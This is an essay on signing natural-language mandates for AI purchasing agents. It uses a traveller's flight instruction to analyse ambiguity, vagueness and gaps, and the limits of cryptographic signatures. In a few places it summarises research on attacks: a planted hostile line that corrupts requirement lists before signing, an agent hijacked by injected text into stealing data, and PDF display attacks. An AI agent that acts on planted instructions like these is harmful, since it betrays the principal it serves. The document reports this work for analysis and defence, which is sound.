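# Signing natural-language instructions, and what a signature over ambiguous text commits to

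## Signed mandates and the ways an instruction can be unclear

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone, such as searching for offers, comparing them, filling in forms and paying. A *mandate* is a signed record in which a person or organisation authorises an agent to act within stated bounds. The *principal* is the person or organisation the agent acts for, and normally signs the mandate.

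A mandate can contain *structured limits*, which are fields that ordinary program code can check, such as a maximum amount, a list of merchants or an expiry date. It can also contain a *purpose text*, in which the principal says in ordinary language what the agent is to do and why. A mandate with both parts is a *hybrid mandate*. Structured limits are good at excluding unwanted purchases, such as a ticket for ten times the expected price, but poor at describing the intended purchase, so the purpose text describes it instead.

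After the signing, a *verifier*, such as a merchant or a payment network, checks the mandate before letting an action through. If someone later disputes the purchase, an *adjudicator*, such as a bank, an arbitrator or a court, decides the dispute. The agent, verifier and adjudicator may each have to apply the purpose text to a case, and any person or model that does so is a *reader*. A *reading* is the set of actions that a given reader, in a given context, takes the text to allow. *Context* means everything outside the signed text that affects its reading, including earlier conversation, the system prompt (an operator's standing instructions to a model), the date, the place and the offers on sale.

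The record matters because the principal is away when the agent acts. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the reference text for an open specification of purchases by AI agents, states that payment systems still assume a human clicks "buy" on a trusted website. Under AP2, a user who is present approves the finished cart, while a user who leaves approves a set of conditions in advance, and the agent later judges whether an offer meets them. One of its examples is an order for two concert tickets close to the main stage for at most 1,000 dollars.

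A principal who sits at the screen never has to define her terms, because she can look at the seats, decide they are too far back, and refuse them. Once she has left, nobody can consult her judgement without calling her back, so the verifier has to work from the record. The adjudicator does too, perhaps months later, with whatever context the parties can still reconstruct.

### Hash, key pair and signature

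A *hash* is a short value of fixed length that a program computes from data of any length. *Hash function*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that it is computationally infeasible to find two different inputs with the same output. So in practice the hash identifies one exact sequence of characters, and even replacing a comma with a full stop changes it.

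A key pair consists of two mathematically related numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone can have. To sign a mandate, the signer's software computes the hash of the record and combines it with the private key to produce the *signature*. Anyone who holds the record, the signature and the public key can check that the three belong together. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a successful check gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* notes that a recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence that the signatory produced it, so the signatory cannot easily disown it later.

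These calculations treat the instruction as a string of characters, so the result is the same whether or not people agree on what counts as "cheap".

### Ana's mandate

Ana has to travel to a conference in Lisbon. She signs a mandate for a travel-booking agent with the following contents:

- maximum total: 400 dollars
- permitted merchants: two named airlines
- expiry: 30 days after signing
- purpose text: "Book a cheap direct flight to Lisbon for the conference, and get me back by the weekend."

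A human assistant who knew Ana would probably manage with this sentence, but it is unclear in at least four ways. In everyday speech and in much legal writing, people call all of these "ambiguity". Schane, in *Ambiguity and Misunderstanding in the Law*, examines three court cases in which someone called the disputed words ambiguous and shows that the problem was different in each. The differences matter to Ana because a fix for one phrase in her text does nothing for the next.

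### Ambiguity: "by the weekend"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) calls an expression *ambiguous*, in the strict sense, if it has more than one meaning in the language. "Bat" is the stock example. The word "by" in a deadline is also ambiguous. If it means "before", Ana has to be home on Friday night, but if it means "no later than", a flight that lands on Sunday evening will do.

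Litigants have fought over the word "by". In *Ruprecht v. Delacamp*, a charter allowed the charterers to cancel if the ship was not ready for loading "by November 20". The crew finished clearing the old cargo shortly before noon that day. The charterers argued that the ship had to be ready before the 20th began, but the judge, relying on dictionaries and earlier cases, held that the phrase meant on or before the date. In the Oregon Supreme Court's *Wachsmuth v. Routledge*, a statute required an appellant to file a transcript "by the second day" of the court's term. Opposing counsel cited decisions from elsewhere that had read "by" as "before". The court declined to follow them, mainly because Oregon lawyers had long treated the second day as included and a change would have hurt people with pending appeals. Both courts included the named day, but the decisions cited in Oregon had not, so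 an agent cannot assume that every later reader will follow the majority.

A writer can remove ambiguity by choosing one meaning and using words that have only that meaning. Travers Smith, a law firm, advises drafters to avoid "by" in deadlines and to write "on or before" if the date counts and "before" if it does not. The firm also recommends stating the hour where it matters and warns about time zones, which is relevant to someone who may leave Lisbon late on Friday and land on Saturday. Swapping one everyday phrase for another is riskier, so Ana would do better with a date. YouGov's *Younger Britons back 'this weekend', but older folks prefer 'next weekend'* reports that when people were asked on a Monday and Tuesday about the weekend just ahead, 40% called it "this weekend" and 56% called it "next weekend". "This" was preferred by 59% of those under 30, while about 70% of those over 50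 preferred "next".

When one sense of an instruction falls within the other, the agent can also sometimes avoid choosing between them. A Friday return satisfies both senses of "by the weekend", whereas a Sunday return satisfies only one, so an agent that finds a suitable Friday flight need not decide which was meant. One of Schane's cases has the same structure. A Swiss company ordered chickens from a New York wholesaler and received stewing hens among the larger birds. The buyer said that "chicken" meant a young bird for broiling or frying, the seller said that it meant any bird of the species, and good dictionaries list both senses. Young birds would have satisfied either one. The judge found support for each sense and ruled against the buyer, who had brought the suit and therefore had to show that the contract used the narrow one. If Ana complained about a Sunday flight, she would be in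 roughly the buyer's position, and her chances would depend a good deal on who had the burden of proof.

### Vagueness: "cheap"

A term is *vague* if it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. A critical-thinking text from the University of Hong Kong includes "cheap" among its standard examples, along with "heavy" and "clever". Suppose direct return fares in the relevant week run from 210 to 395 dollars. The 210-dollar fare is cheap and the 395-dollar fare hardly is, but the 290-dollar fare is a borderline case. Ana's limit of 400 dollars does not settle which fares are cheap, since all of them are below it.

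More information does not help either. The HKU text points out that one can know a man's exact height and still not know whether he is "tall". Similarly, an agent could retrieve every fare on the market and be no closer to an answer about 290 dollars. A dictionary would not settle the question, as another case in Schane's article shows. It concerned a transport exemption for farm goods that were not "manufactured products". The Interstate Commerce Commission and the Department of Agriculture accepted the same dictionary definition of "manufacture" but sincerely disagreed over whether a plucked and gutted chicken met it.

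This case needs a line between cheap and not cheap, and *The Interpretation-Construction Distinction* (Solum, 2010) argues that someone has to draw such lines. Solum separates *interpretation*, which finds out what a text means as a matter of linguistic fact, from *construction*, which gives the text legal effect. Interpretation is usually enough to resolve an ambiguity, because context shows which meaning was intended. If a term is vague, however, the most accurate interpretation is also vague, so whoever decides a borderline case adds something that the language did not contain. Solum is answering John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, who think that the evidence will usually favour one side of a supposedly borderline case and that a careful reader can find out which. He replies that a request not to invite any tall men to a party contains no exact height, and that a reader who claims to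 have found one has misread it. Solum seems to be right about a word like "cheap". Even if he is wrong, Ana's agent and her bank would have to weigh the same evidence and reach the same answer, which is a lot to expect when the price is 290 dollars.

The remedy is a threshold, such as "under 250 dollars" or "within 15 percent of the lowest direct fare on offer at the time of booking". Either one replaces a word that calls for judgement with a condition that code can test, provided the code has access to the fares. But Ana may not know what flights to Lisbon cost when she signs, and a ceiling of 250 dollars would prevent any booking in a week when nothing sells below 260. If she writes "cheap" instead, she leaves the decision to someone who will know the prices. This is presumably why contract drafters are more tolerant of vagueness than of other defects. Adams Drafting's *Sources of Uncertainty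 in Contract Language*, an older post that its author has since replaced with an article, lists six sources of uncertainty and calls all of them pernicious except vagueness, which it considers an essential tool if drafters use it with restraint.

### Dependence on context: "the conference"

An expression is *context-sensitive* if what it picks out varies with the circumstances of use while its meaning in the language stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "I", which refers to a different person depending on who says it but doesn't have a separate sense for each speaker. "The conference" works the same way. If a colleague of Ana's signed exactly the same sentence, the two purpose texts would have the same hash, but the colleague could be going to a different event in a different week.

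The best-known legal example is an English case of 1864, also one of Schane's three. A buyer agreed to take cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships had that name, one leaving in October and one in December, and the parties had different ships in mind without knowing it. Studying the contract could not have revealed the problem, since a proper name has no competing definitions to look up. It came to light only with the second ship. The court held that there was no binding agreement. On Schane's account, this was because no evidence before the court favoured either ship.

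Ana's situation is better if she told the agent about her conference in an earlier conversation and somebody kept a copy. It is worse if Lisbon hosts two events in her field that month and the conversation is gone. In either case, the instruction lacks a fact, and adding the event's name and dates to the text would supply it. Defining "conference" more precisely would not help, because no conference is a borderline case of the one Ana means, and there is no second sense of the word to rule out.

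"By the weekend" also has this problem. A mandate that runs for 30 days covers at least four weekends, and only the date of the conference shows which one is meant. The agent therefore needs to settle both what "by" means and which date "the weekend" refers to. If it settles only the meaning of "by", it may bring Ana home in the wrong week.

### Gaps: baggage fees

A text has a *gap* where its meaning is clear but leaves open a question that bears on whether an action is authorised. Ana did not mention luggage. If the best fare is 370 dollars and a checked bag costs 45, the agent cannot buy both within her 400-dollar limit. It has to choose between that flight without a bag and a less convenient flight that is cheap enough to add one. It could also book the 370-dollar fare and let Ana pay for the bag at the airport. The verifier would then approve the charge because it is below 400 dollars,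 but the trip would cost her 415. There is another gap in the return trip, because Ana asked for a direct flight to Lisbon but did not say whether the flight home had to be direct.

Every instruction leaves some details open, usually harmlessly. If Ana does not care whether she sits at the window, her silence leaves the choice to the agent. Philosophers call such an expression general or under-specified and distinguish it from an ambiguous one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "I ordered filet mignon", which leaves out whether the meat is cooked. A customer who gets it raw will complain in a restaurant but not at a butcher's. People can fill in a missing detail from the setting without noticing that it was missing, and a reader in a different setting may fill it in differently.

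The remedy here is to add a term, e.g. "with one checked bag, fee included in the total", because none of the possible meanings of Ana's words supplies it. If she doesn't add it, others may do so for her. Courts routinely do this with contracts. Shavell (2006) observes that they fill gaps, resolve conflicts and ambiguities, and sometimes replace the parties' express terms with their own. An agent has to fill the gap at checkout, without the time a court has or the chance to hear both sides.

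These distinctions may still matter with a more capable model. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) give the example of the request "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting", which an agent cannot safely carry out until it knows the traveller, the new meeting time, the cabin class and how much extra it may spend. They conjecture that when such conditions are missing, supplying them helps more than further search or longer reasoning by the model, and that the reverse holds once the task is well specified. Their paper is a conceptual framework and reports no experiment, so the conjecture is untested. It fits Ana's case, because no amount of searching for flights will reveal whether she wants to bring a suitcase. If the agent asks her before she signs, her answer can go into the text. If it asks afterwards, she has to be available to answer, although the mandate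 was meant to let the agent act without her.

### Conflict between the text and a limit

Suppose the only direct flights on the two named airlines cost 430 dollars. The text requires a direct flight, but the 400-dollar limit excludes them all. This is a *conflict*, and settling the sense of a word, a threshold, a fact or a missing detail about luggage would not resolve it. It calls for a *precedence rule*, which determines which part of a mandate governs when two parts conflict. Unclarity can still make it hard to tell whether there is a conflict. A direct fare of 395 dollars is within the limit, but whether it conflicts with the purpose text depends on where one draws the line for "cheap".

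A dispute over Ana's ticket can thus depend on three questions. The first is what her signature fixed beyond a sequence of characters. The second is what determines the meaning of those characters: Ana's intention, the agent's reading, an ordinary reader's understanding, or a procedure the parties agreed on beforehand. This second question arises at the moment of payment only if a verifier has to apply the purpose text, which depends on the format of the mandate, e.g. the Agent Payments Protocol or Verifiable Intent, another specification for signed instructions to agents. The third is which part of the mandate governs when the text, on the reading that prevails, and the structured limits call for different actions.

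## What a digital signature over text fixes and what it leaves open

Suppose the agent books Ana a return flight that lands on Sunday evening, and she complains to her bank. The bank retrieves the mandate, checks the signature and finds it valid. This shows that the mandate contains the same characters as on the day of signing. It does not show that Ana saw those characters on her screen, that she agreed to them, or that they mean what the agent took them to mean. The bank needs further evidence to establish what Ana saw and agreed to, and careful design can supply some of it. But better signing equipment would not help to answer whether "by the weekend" includes Sunday.

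### Why fixing the text does not fix the reading

A signature scheme is usually considered secure if someone who has obtained signatures on messages of their choice still cannot produce a valid signature on a new message. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) applies this condition to the missions of robots controlled by language models.

Neither signing nor checking takes a reader or a context as an input, whereas a reading depends on both. Write t for the purpose text and R(t, r, c) for the reading that reader r arrives at in context c. Then:

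1. Ana's signature is valid for t and, in practice, for no other text. Finding two texts with the same hash is infeasible, even for an agent that drafts the mandate itself and could prepare both versions in advance.
2. R(t, r, c) can vary with r and c as well as with t.
3. The agent and the bank can therefore hold the same t and arrive at different readings, R(t, agent, c₁) and R(t, bank, c₂).
4. The signature check succeeds for both of them, so it cannot show which reading is right.

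The argument depends on its second step, which holds better for some parts of a mandate than for others. Any two verifiers that compare a price with Ana's 400-dollar maximum will get the same answer, provided they agree on what the total includes. So for this field, fixing the characters nearly fixes the result. For the purpose text, the same characters can give different results. If Ana's colleague signs the same sentence but is going to another event, c changes, and if the agent accepts a 290-dollar fare as cheap but the bank does not, r changes.

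Words have public meanings, so a person who signs a text has also signed its meaning, as far as the shared language settles it. No competent reader of English thinks that "Lisbon" could mean Porto, and because nobody can change the word after signing, Ana can rely on that. The shared language rules out many actions in this way. But the Friday flight and the Sunday flight both fit the text, and the signature doesn't settle which one was meant.

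Comparing hashes also doesn't show whether two parties agree about what to do. If Ana writes "Get me back by the weekend" meaning Friday and the agent understands Sunday, their copies still have the same hash, so comparing hashes won't reveal the misunderstanding. Different hashes don't show disagreement either, since "on or before 14 May" and "no later than 14 May" set the same deadline but have unrelated hashes.

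*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested signatures in a system where one language model extracts the requirements from a user's request, program code signs the resulting list, and other models work from it. The tasks were synthetic and used whole-number settings so that code could score every decision exactly. When a scripted attacker rewrote a requirement in transit, signed lists never led to a decision that violated the user's request, while unsigned lists did so 79.2% of the time. However, the signature check also fails when an intermediate model re-encodes a signed list for an innocent reason, such as shortening it, even if every requirement keeps its meaning.

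The researchers then placed one hostile line where the first model would read it before anything was signed. With signed lists, the share of runs that ended in a violation rose from 14.6% to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7% to 97.2% for gemma-4-12b. In every violation under attack, the list was already wrong when the code signed it. Checks before signing blocked all of these violations, but this was a best case, because the attacks followed fixed templates and the researchers had derived the checks' word lists from those templates. The checks also refused between 11% and 46% of harmless requests, depending on the model.

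*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which describes a way of tying high-risk actions to a trusted record of intent, gives a similar example about payments. If an earlier step enters the wrong recipient in the record, the system will detect a later attempt to substitute someone else, but not the original mistake.

These cases are errors, a simpler problem than Ana's. Each requirement in the experiment had one correct version, and the remaining violations disappeared when Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a correct list. Nobody could supply a correct list for "cheap", because a 290-dollar fare is a borderline case. Even with a perfect extraction before signing, Ana's agent and her bank could still disagree about whether that fare is cheap.

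Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, call a related problem the "semantic intent gap". They consider it a category error to assume that cryptographic correctness implies semantic correctness. In their example, an attacker hijacks an agent's reasoning by planting text in its input. Secure hardware confirms that the right code is running, and a cryptographic proof confirms that the agent may open a database, while the agent steals the data. They leave open whether cryptography can ever prove intent. The prospects look worse for unclear text than for a hijacked agent. Better instruments might detect a hijacking, because it happens inside the system, but they couldn't recover the price Ana meant by "cheap" if she had none in mind.

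### What canonicalisation removes

Some differences between characters do not matter even to a computer. Mandates often travel as JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields. These two records contain the same data:

`{"currency":"USD","max":400}`

`{ "max": 400.0, "currency": "USD" }`

Reordering the fields of a JSON record, changing the spaces between them or adding a zero to the end of a decimal doesn't change what the record means, but it does change the hash. If a merchant's software re-saves a signed record with different formatting, the signature check fails even though nobody has tampered with the record.

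*Canonicalisation* converts every such record to one standard form before hashing. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, RFC 8785, 2020) sorts the fields, removes the spaces between them and writes each number in a single way. It turns both records above into the first one.

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for orders between shopping platforms and merchants, has an *AP2 Mandates Extension* that requires this scheme for mandates but not for ordinary requests, which the recipient verifies at once over the same connection. A mandate may be needed as evidence months later, after platforms, merchants, payment processors and card networks have each handled it and perhaps rewritten the JSON. Another solution, which AP2 uses for disputes, is for the parties to store mandates in the exact encoded form that the software hashed.

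According to UCP, the scheme makes "semantically identical JSON" identical byte for byte. "Semantically identical" here means having the same fields with the same values. Ana's whole purpose text is the value of one field, and canonicalisation leaves its wording unchanged. The two ways of writing the 14 May deadline therefore still have different hashes, and "by the weekend" still has two senses.

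Under this scheme, even two mandates that look exactly alike can have different hashes. Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, has a Latin letter "a" and a Cyrillic one, which most fonts draw identically. It also has two ways to write "é", as a single character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. Unicode's normalisation procedure unifies the two forms of "é", but not the two letters "a". RFC 8785 leaves normalisation out and requires software to preserve text as it is, which is sensible because a signing tool should not silently alter people's words. If a merchant's web address contains the look-alike letter, Ana may believe she is approving one company while her mandate permits another.

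*AuthGuard-R* avoids most of these difficulties by signing only a structured description of the robot's mission. That description controls what the robot does, and the operator's sentence is kept to explain the mission to people. The description leaves far less room for different readings, but someone or something must first turn the sentence into that description.

### What the signer saw

A digital signature covers encoded data, but the signer reads only what a program displays from that data. Landrock and Pedersen (1998) named the property the signer needs "what you see is what you sign". Jøsang, Povey and Ho replied in *What You See Is Not Always What You Sign* (2002) that one file can look different on different systems, so the signer and a later reader may see different content under the same valid signature. The problem persisted in PDF, the most familiar format for signed documents.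 In *Shadow Attacks* (2021), Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann found that 16 of the 29 PDF viewers they tested, including Adobe Acrobat, could display content the signer had never seen and still report the signature as valid.

AP2 uses an interface called a *Trusted Surface* to show an agent's mandate to the user, obtain consent and create the signature. The interface must consist of deterministic code, without a language model. The documentation gives the example of buying a rabbit for 150 dollars through a digital wallet. The agent sends the wallet a request that contains two separate objects. The first holds the material for the confirmation screen: the merchant's name, the amount "USD 150.00" and a table with one line for an "Adult Holland Lop Rabbit". The second holds the mandates, where the price appears in cents as 15000 and the description of the rabbit is inside an encoded checkout record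 that the merchant has signed.

In the example the two objects agree, but a faulty or hijacked agent could send two that do not. This falls within AP2's threat model, under which implementers should treat every agent as a potential attacker. The wallet has to provide the protection, either by comparing the two objects or by drawing the screen directly from the mandates. The example includes no such comparison, although the specification makes the Trusted Surface responsible for displaying the mandate's content. If the objects differed and the wallet signed both without comparing them, Ana would have approved the purchase shown on the screen but authorised a different one in the data. The signed objects would at least give her proof of the mismatch when she disputed the payment.

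According to AP2, once the checks for a dispute have succeeded, the mandates can serve as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. For the user, this is true only if the Trusted Surface displayed the mandates faithfully. An adjudicator cannot establish that by recomputing hashes, and would have to examine the software or trust its supplier.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) separates the display from the signature even further. It proposes using passkeys to authorise agents, chiefly those that write and publish software. A passkey is a private key that a phone, computer or security device holds for its owner, who typically unlocks it with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. When the owner logs in to a website, the device signs a short value called a challenge, together with flags that record whether someone was present and whether the device verified who it was. In Ganesan's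 design, the challenge is the hash of the mandate, so people can sign mandates with the passkeys they already have. But the device receives only the hash, from which it cannot recover the mandate. A separate program rewrites the draft mandate in plain language and shows this version to the person, who then signs.

The person therefore knows what she is signing only through that program. If its plain-language version left out a permission, the passkey would still sign the complete mandate, and every later check would succeed. Ganesan reduces the risk by running the program separately from the agent, where the language model cannot reach it. For high-risk actions, the program also sends a summary of the single action to the person's own device for a fresh signature. One action is easier to summarise accurately than a broad grant of permissions. He has not built a full version, reports no measurements,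 and acknowledges that user studies would have to show whether people read such prompts carefully.

A program must translate a field such as 15000 into words before most people can understand it, and it can make a mistake. But it can show the purpose text exactly as Ana wrote it. Look-alike characters aside, the purpose text is therefore the easiest part of her mandate to display correctly, even though its meaning is the least settled.

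### Assent, and what the law attaches to it

A valid signature shows that someone or something used the private key. Showing that Ana used it, and intended to approve the mandate, requires more evidence. The flags in a passkey signature help because they record that the device verified its user at the time, but they do not show that she read the mandate.

The signing key does not always belong to Ana. In one of UCP's two arrangements, a trusted platform asks for the user's consent and then signs with a key on its own server. The platform must not create a mandate without explicit consent, and the merchant trusts that its signature implies such consent. If the platform's software signed without asking, the signature check would still succeed, and the merchant would have good evidence of what the platform did but only indirect evidence of what Ana did. In the other arrangement, Ana's own wallet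 signs with a key tied to her payment credential, which gives the merchant more direct evidence of what she did.

Under the European Union's eIDAS Regulation of 2014, a court may not reject an electronic signature as evidence merely because it is electronic. An "advanced" signature must identify the signatory, be uniquely linked to her, be made with data she can keep under her sole control, and make any later change to the signed data detectable. A "qualified" signature also requires a certified signing device and a certificate from a supervised provider, and it has the same legal effect as a handwritten signature. Only a natural person can be a signatory. Organisations use electronic seals, which are evidence of a document's origin and integrity. A signature made with a platform's server key is similar to a seal in this respect, and it does not show that a customer agreed.

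Under the regulation, a qualified device must not alter the data or prevent them from being shown to the signatory before she signs, but there is no duty to make sure that she sees them.

The Model Law on Electronic Signatures (2001), a template for national laws from the United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL), describes an electronic signature as data that may serve to identify the signatory and to indicate her approval of the information in a message. It therefore covers assent as well as identity. But the information she approves may be open to more than one interpretation, and the model law has no rule for choosing between them. eIDAS has no such rule either, and it leaves the existing law on the conclusion and validity of contracts in place. If Ana had signed her sentence on paper before witnesses, a court would still have to decide whether "by the weekend" included Sunday.

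*Mandato* (2026) proposes a format for agent mandates that combines legal and technical mechanisms. An eIDAS certificate, an organisation's seal or a credential from an EU digital identity wallet establishes the principal's identity, and the principal signs a canonical form of the whole record. The permissions are precise because they are written in a deliberately narrow language of exact values, fixed lists, numeric ranges and similar tests. The signature does not add this precision, so Ana's sentence would be just as unclear in a record with the same certificate and canonical form.

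### Whether such a signature is worth having

A signature leaves the meaning of a purpose text open, but it settles the wording, which an oral instruction cannot do. Without a signature, Ana might say that she wrote "by Friday" while the company that runs the agent produces a log containing "by Sunday night". The bank would have to decide whose record to believe before it could consider what either phrase allowed. With a signed text, Ana cannot add "with one checked bag" after seeing the airline's fees, and the company cannot change "direct" to "direct if possible" after booking a connection. They can argue only about what the existing words allow.

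The signature also helps because Ana signed before anyone knew which flight the agent would choose. By the time of the dispute, each side knows which wording would have helped its case and has a reason to remember the instruction that way. Each side can still favour the reading that suits it, but the signed text removes the easier option of changing the words.

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that every consequential action of an agent should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They find few documented deployments that reliably achieve all three. A signature over a purpose text helps people trace and challenge an action because it links the principal to the exact words and preserves them. It helps keep the agent within what was delegated only to the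 extent that readers agree on what the text allows.

Descriptions of signed mandates therefore need some care. AP2 aims for "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent". That is a fair description when a user signs a finished cart with a named product and a price, and the screen was accurate. If she signs an instruction to find a "cheap" fare, the signature proves that she authorised those words, but we still have to infer whether she intended to accept a particular fare. Armesto and Kolb say that prompts are not durable contracts, and they want agreements to list acceptance criteria and forbidden interpretations. Signing a prompt makes its wording durable but does not add the missing criteria.

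A more radical response is to give ordinary language no authority at all. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that "Handle my travel" leaves open which airports are acceptable and whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket, and concludes that software should translate such instructions into limits that machines can enforce. Verifiers would then have something definite to check, but the translator would still have to interpret the instruction, for example by deciding what counts as cheap. If it made an error, the result would still receive a valid signature, as happened in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. The advantage is that the translator decides before signing, when Ana can still look at the result and reject it.

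A signature over free text protects an instruction only to the extent that the text is complete. Suppose the words "the conference" refer to an event that Ana named in an earlier chat, which nobody signed. Neither side can alter the signed sentence, but either can misrepresent the chat, which changes what the sentence allows just as effectively as altering a word. The more a mandate relies on unsigned context, the more of the dispute will concern matters that the signature does not protect.

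## Five accounts of what the signer is committed to

To decide Ana's complaint about the Sunday flight, her bank needs a view about what she took on by signing. There are at least five candidates:

- the *string account*: she is committed to the characters and to nothing more
- the *intention account*: she is committed to what she had in mind
- the *reasonable-reader account*: she is committed to what a reasonable person would take the words to mean
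- the *named-reader account*: she is committed to whatever a particular reader, such as a given model, says they mean
- the *range account*: she is committed to any reading within a reasonable range, so she bears the risk of her own unclear wording

"Committed" here means that Ana has to accept a booking as hers and pay for it.

Suppose the conference ends at noon on a Friday, and everyone agrees that "the weekend" is the one that follows. The permitted airlines have direct flights home that land on Friday evening, Saturday morning, Sunday evening and the following Tuesday, all within Ana's 400-dollar limit. She wrote "by the weekend" because her family is having lunch on Saturday. A Saturday morning flight would have suited her, but she told nobody about the lunch. The agent took the text to allow a Sunday return and booked the Sunday flight because it was cheaper than the Friday and Saturday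 ones.

### Only the string

A signature check tests the characters of a text, so one might infer that the signer is committed to nothing beyond them. Ana's obligations would then come only from the structured limits, and the purpose text would be a note that doesn't bind her. All four flights are within the limits, so she would have to accept any of them, including the one on Tuesday.

This account is attractive because a merchant can check a mandate without interpreting the purpose text. Banks have long handled letters of credit in a similar way. The bank promises to pay a seller who presents certain documents, and courts have traditionally required those documents to match the buyer's terms very closely. Bank staff can compare wording, but they rarely know whether a different phrase means the same thing in the seller's trade. However, this method compares one text with another, whereas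 Ana's bank has to compare a text with a flight, so it needs to know what the text requires.

One could try to supply this by saying that Ana signed the string together with its dictionary meaning. The philosopher David Kaplan drew a distinction that shows why this is too little. In "Demonstratives", which circulated from 1977 and appeared in print in 1989, he separated the *character* of an expression from its *content*. The character is the standing meaning, which works as a rule: for each context, it gives what the expression says there. The content is what the expression says in one particular context. If Ana and her colleague each say "I fly home tomorrow", their sentences have the same character but different contents, and one can be true while the other is false. In outline:

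character: context → content

content: circumstances → true or false

For an instruction, the second step gives "complied with" or "not complied with". The bank can check a flight only against a content, and a dictionary supplies at most a character. So if Ana's text said "fly me home tomorrow", the bank would need a context as well as a dictionary to work out who should fly, where and on what day.

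Anyone interpreting a signed mandate would also have to decide which context to use. If Ana signs an instruction containing "tomorrow" on 4 May and the agent reads it on 5 May, the word could mean the 5th or the 6th. On Kaplan's theory, the relevant context is the one in which the speaker produces the sentence, so "tomorrow" means the 5th. But that theory makes the answering-machine message "I am not here now" false, since the speaker was there when she recorded it. Stefano Predelli argued in 1998 that the relevant context for such messages is the one the speaker intends, which here is the moment when someone calls. A mandate is also a message for later use, and its text doesn't show which context its author intended.

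Kaplan's distinction between character and content doesn't help with "by". He gives an ambiguous word a separate character for each sense, and a reader has to choose one before context can supply a content.

Someone who likes the string account might reply that Ana should sign more text, including a definition of every doubtful word. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains a well-known argument that no amount of text can complete this job. Imagine a person who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", where

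x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

If so, she should have answered 5. All her past answers fit both rules. She might reply that she learned to add by counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can give "count" an equally strange meaning that fits her past counting. Any text she offers as an interpretation of the rule needs its own interpretation. Kripke's Wittgenstein concludes that no fact about her alone settles which rule she followed, and that we credit her with addition because her answers agree with her community's. John McDowell and others reject this conclusion and think the regress shows only that following a rule cannot always require interpreting it. On both views, the words of a definition do not by themselves determine how to apply it.

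This argument shows that a definition works because its readers already apply its terms in the same way. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer varies from phrase to phrase. The argument is easy to overstate, because it applies to "400 dollars" as much as to "cheap", yet readers rarely disagree about "400 dollars". A deadline of "23:59 on Friday 14 May, Lisbon time" would settle almost every real dispute about her return, even if a sceptic could still object.

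A more practical objection to the string account is that it discards most of what Ana asked for. Her limits cover the price, the airlines and the expiry date. "Lisbon" appears only in the purpose text, so on the string account a 300-dollar ticket to Oslo would be within the agent's authority. A mandate with fields for the destination and the dates would lose less, and the account is best understood as an argument for having such fields. It is hard to believe as an account of what Ana agreed to, because the sentence she signed mentioned Lisbon.

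### What the signer had in mind

On the intention account, the agent's authority comes from what the principal wants, and her words are evidence of that want. Ana wanted to be home for lunch on Saturday, so she has to accept the Friday or the Saturday flight, but not the Sunday one.

The account is most convincing when the agent knows what Ana meant. If she had told it about the lunch, it could hardly justify a Sunday flight by citing a dictionary definition. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law on people who act for others, supports this account. Under section 2.02, an agent's interpretation is reasonable if it reflects a meaning the agent knows the principal gives to the words. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2024) reprints the section and includes an exercise in which a photographer authorises a business manager to endorse and deposit cheques. The manager understands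 from the photographer's statements that she may not make other agreements. She then endorses a publisher's cheque that has a line printed on the back stating that endorsement releases all claims. Under section 2.02 she has no actual authority to release the photographer's claims, because she knew the photographer had not meant to give her any.

*Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), the Court of Exchequer case about two ships named *Peerless*, seems at first to support the intention account. The seller tendered 125 bales of cotton from the *Peerless* that sailed in December. The buyers refused them because they had meant the one that sailed in October, and the seller sued. His counsel argued that it did not matter which ship carried the cotton, and that the buyers' intention counted for nothing unless they had stated it when they made the contract. Chief Baron Pollock objected that one might as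 well say that a contract for goods in warehouse A could be met with similar goods from warehouse B. The buyers' counsel replied that the two sides had meant different ships, so there was no meeting of minds and no binding contract. The court stopped him there and gave judgment for the buyers.

However, the court gave no reasons, and the remark about a meeting of minds is counsel's. *Swarb*'s case summary, *Raffles v Wichelhaus and Another*, explains the result without relying on private thoughts: the offer and the acceptance used the same words, which could objectively refer to either ship. Nobody had proved what either side meant, because the court was deciding only whether the buyers' story, if true, would be a defence. So *Raffles* fits the intention account but doesn't establish it.

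The outcome in *Raffles* would also fit Ana's case badly. A contract between two people who meant different things can fail before either has performed it, and each keeps what they had. Ana's agent has already bought a ticket from an airline that knew nothing about the lunch. If the booking failed whenever the agent had misunderstood her, the airline would bear a loss it could not have prevented.

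The main difficulty with the intention account is that only Ana has direct access to what she had in mind. If fares fell by half after the booking, she could claim to have meant a different weekend, and the signed text would give the airline little protection. She may also have had nothing in mind about the case in dispute. If a delayed flight had landed at twenty past midnight on Saturday, her intention might not have settled whether that was "by the weekend". This problem arises even if we reject Kripke's scepticism, because people rarely think through every case when they write a sentence.

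### What a reasonable reader would understand

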